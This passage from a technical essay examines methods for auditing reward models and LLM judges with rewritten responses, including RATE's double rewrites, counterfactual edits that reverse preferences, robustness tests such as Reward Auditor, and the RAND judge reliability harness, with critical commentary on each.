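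Rewriting can also destroy content that the next rewrite can't recover. A summary of treatments for anxiety scored 0.164, and its unhelpful version, "There are pills and talking," scored 0.047. GPT-4o then tried to make that version helpful again without the prompt or the original, so it asked for more details, and the result scored 0.040. The double comparison therefore gives helpfulness a slightly negative value in this example. Reber and colleagues print seven randomly drawn examples that started out helpful, and in three of them the restored version scored below the unhelpful one. Across the seven, the single comparison averages 0.038 and the double comparison about zero. The single comparison may well be more accurate for helpfulness. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the prompt could cause problems for such attributes.

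### Planted correlations and public reward models

To check RATE against a known answer, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. Making a review longer should hardly change whether it counts as positive, so the true effect of length should be close to zero. They assembled 11 collections of about 9,000 film reviews, each half long and half short, half positive and half negative. Across the collections, the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. In the last collection, every long review was positive and every short one negative, so the ordinary comparison of long and short reviews showed a large effect of length. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero in all 11 collections.

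In a similar test, they used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, to measure the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores. As they made helpful responses more likely to be complex, the ordinary estimate grew, while RATE's barely changed. The estimate from single rewrites was also nearly constant, though less so than RATE's. A stable estimate shows that the planted correlation doesn't affect it, but an estimate with a constant error would also be stable. The test on film reviews is better evidence because the researchers had an expected value to compare the estimates with.

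They then applied RATE to three public reward models. The ordinary comparison showed a larger length bias in FsfairX than RATE did. Another group had designed OffsetBias to remove several of FsfairX's biases. It no longer favored length by RATE's measure, but it penalized complexity. ArmoRM avoided both problems.

The choice between single and double rewrites matters a good deal here. The published samples include eight randomly drawn answers from ELI5, a collection of forum explanations, with ArmoRM's score for each version. The originals scored between 0.079 and 0.140, and the average effects of greater length are:

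| Originals | Single comparison | Double comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Four long answers | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| All eight | 0.019 | 0.002 |

Eight answers are too few to measure a bias, but they show where the discrepancy comes from. Most of the apparent reward for length was a reward for GPT-4o's rewriting. When GPT-4o lengthened the four short answers and then shortened them again, they scored 0.025 higher on average than the originals.

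ArmoRM's good result doesn't extend to reward models in general. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues) found that length bias persists in five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, along with a bias toward the styles of particular language models. Developers can also use rewrites to reduce length bias. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) trains reward models on rewritten pairs that separate content quality from wordiness.

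### Edits that reverse a preference

RATE averages over many responses, but a developer may want to know why a reward model preferred one particular response to another. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) edit both responses and check whether the preference reverses. They call an edited response a counterfactual if it reverses the preference and a semifactual if it doesn't. They require every edited response to be grammatical and meaningful, which rules out random changes to words or characters.

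The method uses 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in the two responses. It then rewrites the preferred response to be worse on that attribute, or the rejected response to be better, concentrating on those words. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which its edit reverses the preference.

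Jiang and colleagues tested three small reward models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. Editing either response could reverse the preference in 69% of comparisons about harmlessness, 80% about helpfulness and 33% from HelpSteer2, which has much longer responses. Two methods that didn't use attributes reversed the preference at most 26% of the time, but neither deliberately made the preferred response worse and the rejected one better.

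Only one of the three reward models was trained on harmlessness data. As expected, its flip rates for preferred responses were highest for attributes such as harmlessness and avoiding an answer. On a question about betting on dog fights, it correctly preferred a response that declined to help, but its score for that response rose when GPT-4o added disrespectful language or incorrect information. Two 8-billion-parameter reward models also favored disrespectful edits.

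GPT-4o rewrites each response only once, so the scores also reflect how the reward model values GPT-4o's style. If that style earns extra points, damaging edits to preferred responses will reverse too few preferences, and improving edits to rejected responses will reverse too many. Flip rates also depend on the original gap in scores. An edit that changes a score by 2 points can reverse a preference with a gap of 1 but not one with a gap of 3, so the same reward model can appear more sensitive on a dataset where the original scores are close.

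### Edits that should leave the verdict alone

Other researchers make changes that shouldn't matter and check whether the verdict stays the same. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses ten kinds of edit. Five apply to the prompt, such as adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and five apply to the responses, including synonyms, longer wording, new formatting and translation. For each preference pair, the researchers compute the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins, before and after the edit. The effect size is the average drop in this probability divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To test whether the effect could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the drops many times and count how often the result is as large as the real one.

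They applied this to 26 reward models, including some general language models, on chat prompts. They write that 21 failed, though their results table shows a significant drop on at least one edit for 22. Translation significantly lowered confidence in all 22, synonyms in 20, and longer wording in only 4. The largest drop after translation was 0.74 standard deviations, for OffsetBias.

The low count for longer wording is consistent with the findings of length bias, because Zang and colleagues edit both responses in a pair. If a reward model adds 5 points to every long answer, both scores rise equally and the difference between them stays the same. Their test detects edits that make two responses harder to tell apart, whereas RATE detects edits that raise or lower a single response's score. Some of the edits may also affect quality, since a synonym can change the meaning and a translated answer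 may be useless to the person who asked.

They also trained language models with ten of these reward models, five with small drops and five with large ones, once on clean data and once on edited data. The larger a reward model's drop, the less often the language model trained on edited data beat the one trained on clean data (rank correlation −0.88). Choosing reward models from the two extremes tends to make such a correlation stronger than it would be across all 26.

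For LLM judges, an edit's effect is hard to interpret without knowing how much the verdict varies when nothing changes. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, include this control in a testing tool from the RAND Corporation. They tested four judges on student essays graded from 1 to 6 and on two collections about harmful requests. The table shows how often, on average, a judge's verdict matched the expected one:

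| Change to the response | Essays (%) | HarmBench (%) | FORTRESS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, repeated as it was | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Paraphrased | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Made longer | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Layout changed (three kinds) | 35.0–52.5 | 50.0–61.7 | 72.5–82.5 |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | Not tested | 63.3 | 50.0 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout do more harm than changes in wording. The essay results can't establish this, because the judges matched the expected grade on only 37.5% of unaltered essays, less often than on paraphrased ones. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more damage than changing the layout. Most tests also used only about ten responses per judge. Comparing each verdict with the same judge's verdict on the original would help, since a judge that consistently disagrees with the expected grade will fail every row even if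 no edit affects it.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, leave both candidate answers untouched and change only the conditions of judging, such as the order of the answers or the strictness of the instructions. They want to predict when a panel of LLM judges has reached the wrong verdict on a particular item. They model the log-odds that judge $j$ gives to one of the two answers for item $i$ under condition $c$ as

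$$a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc}$$

plus random error. Here $q_i$ is the panel's shared preference and $a_j$ is how strongly the judge follows it. The term $b_j$ is the judge's general leaning, $\delta_c$ is the effect of the condition on all judges, and $\kappa_{jc}$ is its extra effect on this one. A risk score then combines uncertainty in the shared preference, mismatch between individual judges and the rest of the panel, and sensitivity to the conditions.

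Averaged over five benchmarks, the judge panels were wrong 27% of the time. They were wrong 14.7% of the time on the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, compared with 17.4% on the half chosen using the best simpler measure of uncertainty. In one case every judge chose the answer that people did not prefer, but the sensitivity measure was at the very top of its range.

It is unclear how much the changed conditions contributed to this improvement, because the risk score also did better on two benchmarks that had no changed conditions. The sensitivity measure applies the estimated general effects of each condition to the item's estimated preference, so it doesn't directly record whether a verdict reversed when the answers were swapped. Two items with the same estimates would get the same sensitivity even if the judges had reversed their verdict on only one of them. Swapping the answers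 and judging them again would directly test whether a single verdict is stable.

### Limits of rewriting

Rewriting whole responses can't determine which words earned a score. A researcher could have a model rewrite many solutions like the pen one, with and without their working, to estimate how much showing the working changes a reward model's score on average. That wouldn't measure how much "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars" contributed to the score of one particular solution. The researcher could come closer by telling the model to remove only that sentence and smooth over the gap, but this is deletion again, and an LLM judge's score may not reflect the loss, as happened with the clinical notes.

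RATE's estimates also hold only for text in the rewriter's style. Both texts in a double comparison come from GPT-4o, and if a reward model gives certain styles higher scores, length or sentiment may affect its scores differently in forum posts full of slang. Reber and colleagues used only GPT-4o, so repeating the procedure with another developer's rewriter would show how much the estimates depend on the rewriter.

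The instruction to the rewriter partly defines the attribute. "More helpful" and "more helpful, with additional relevant information" produce different rewrites, and estimates based on the second will include some of the effect of length. The attribute also doesn't apply to some texts. A neutral question about folding clothes so that they are "always the same size" has no sentiment to reverse, and two rewrites changed the phrase to "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples, revised their instructions until the rewrites looked right, and dropped datasets where the attribute didn't apply. Their judgment of what counts as helpful or positive is therefore part of the measurement, and a reported effect of helpfulness is hard to interpret without the exact instruction.
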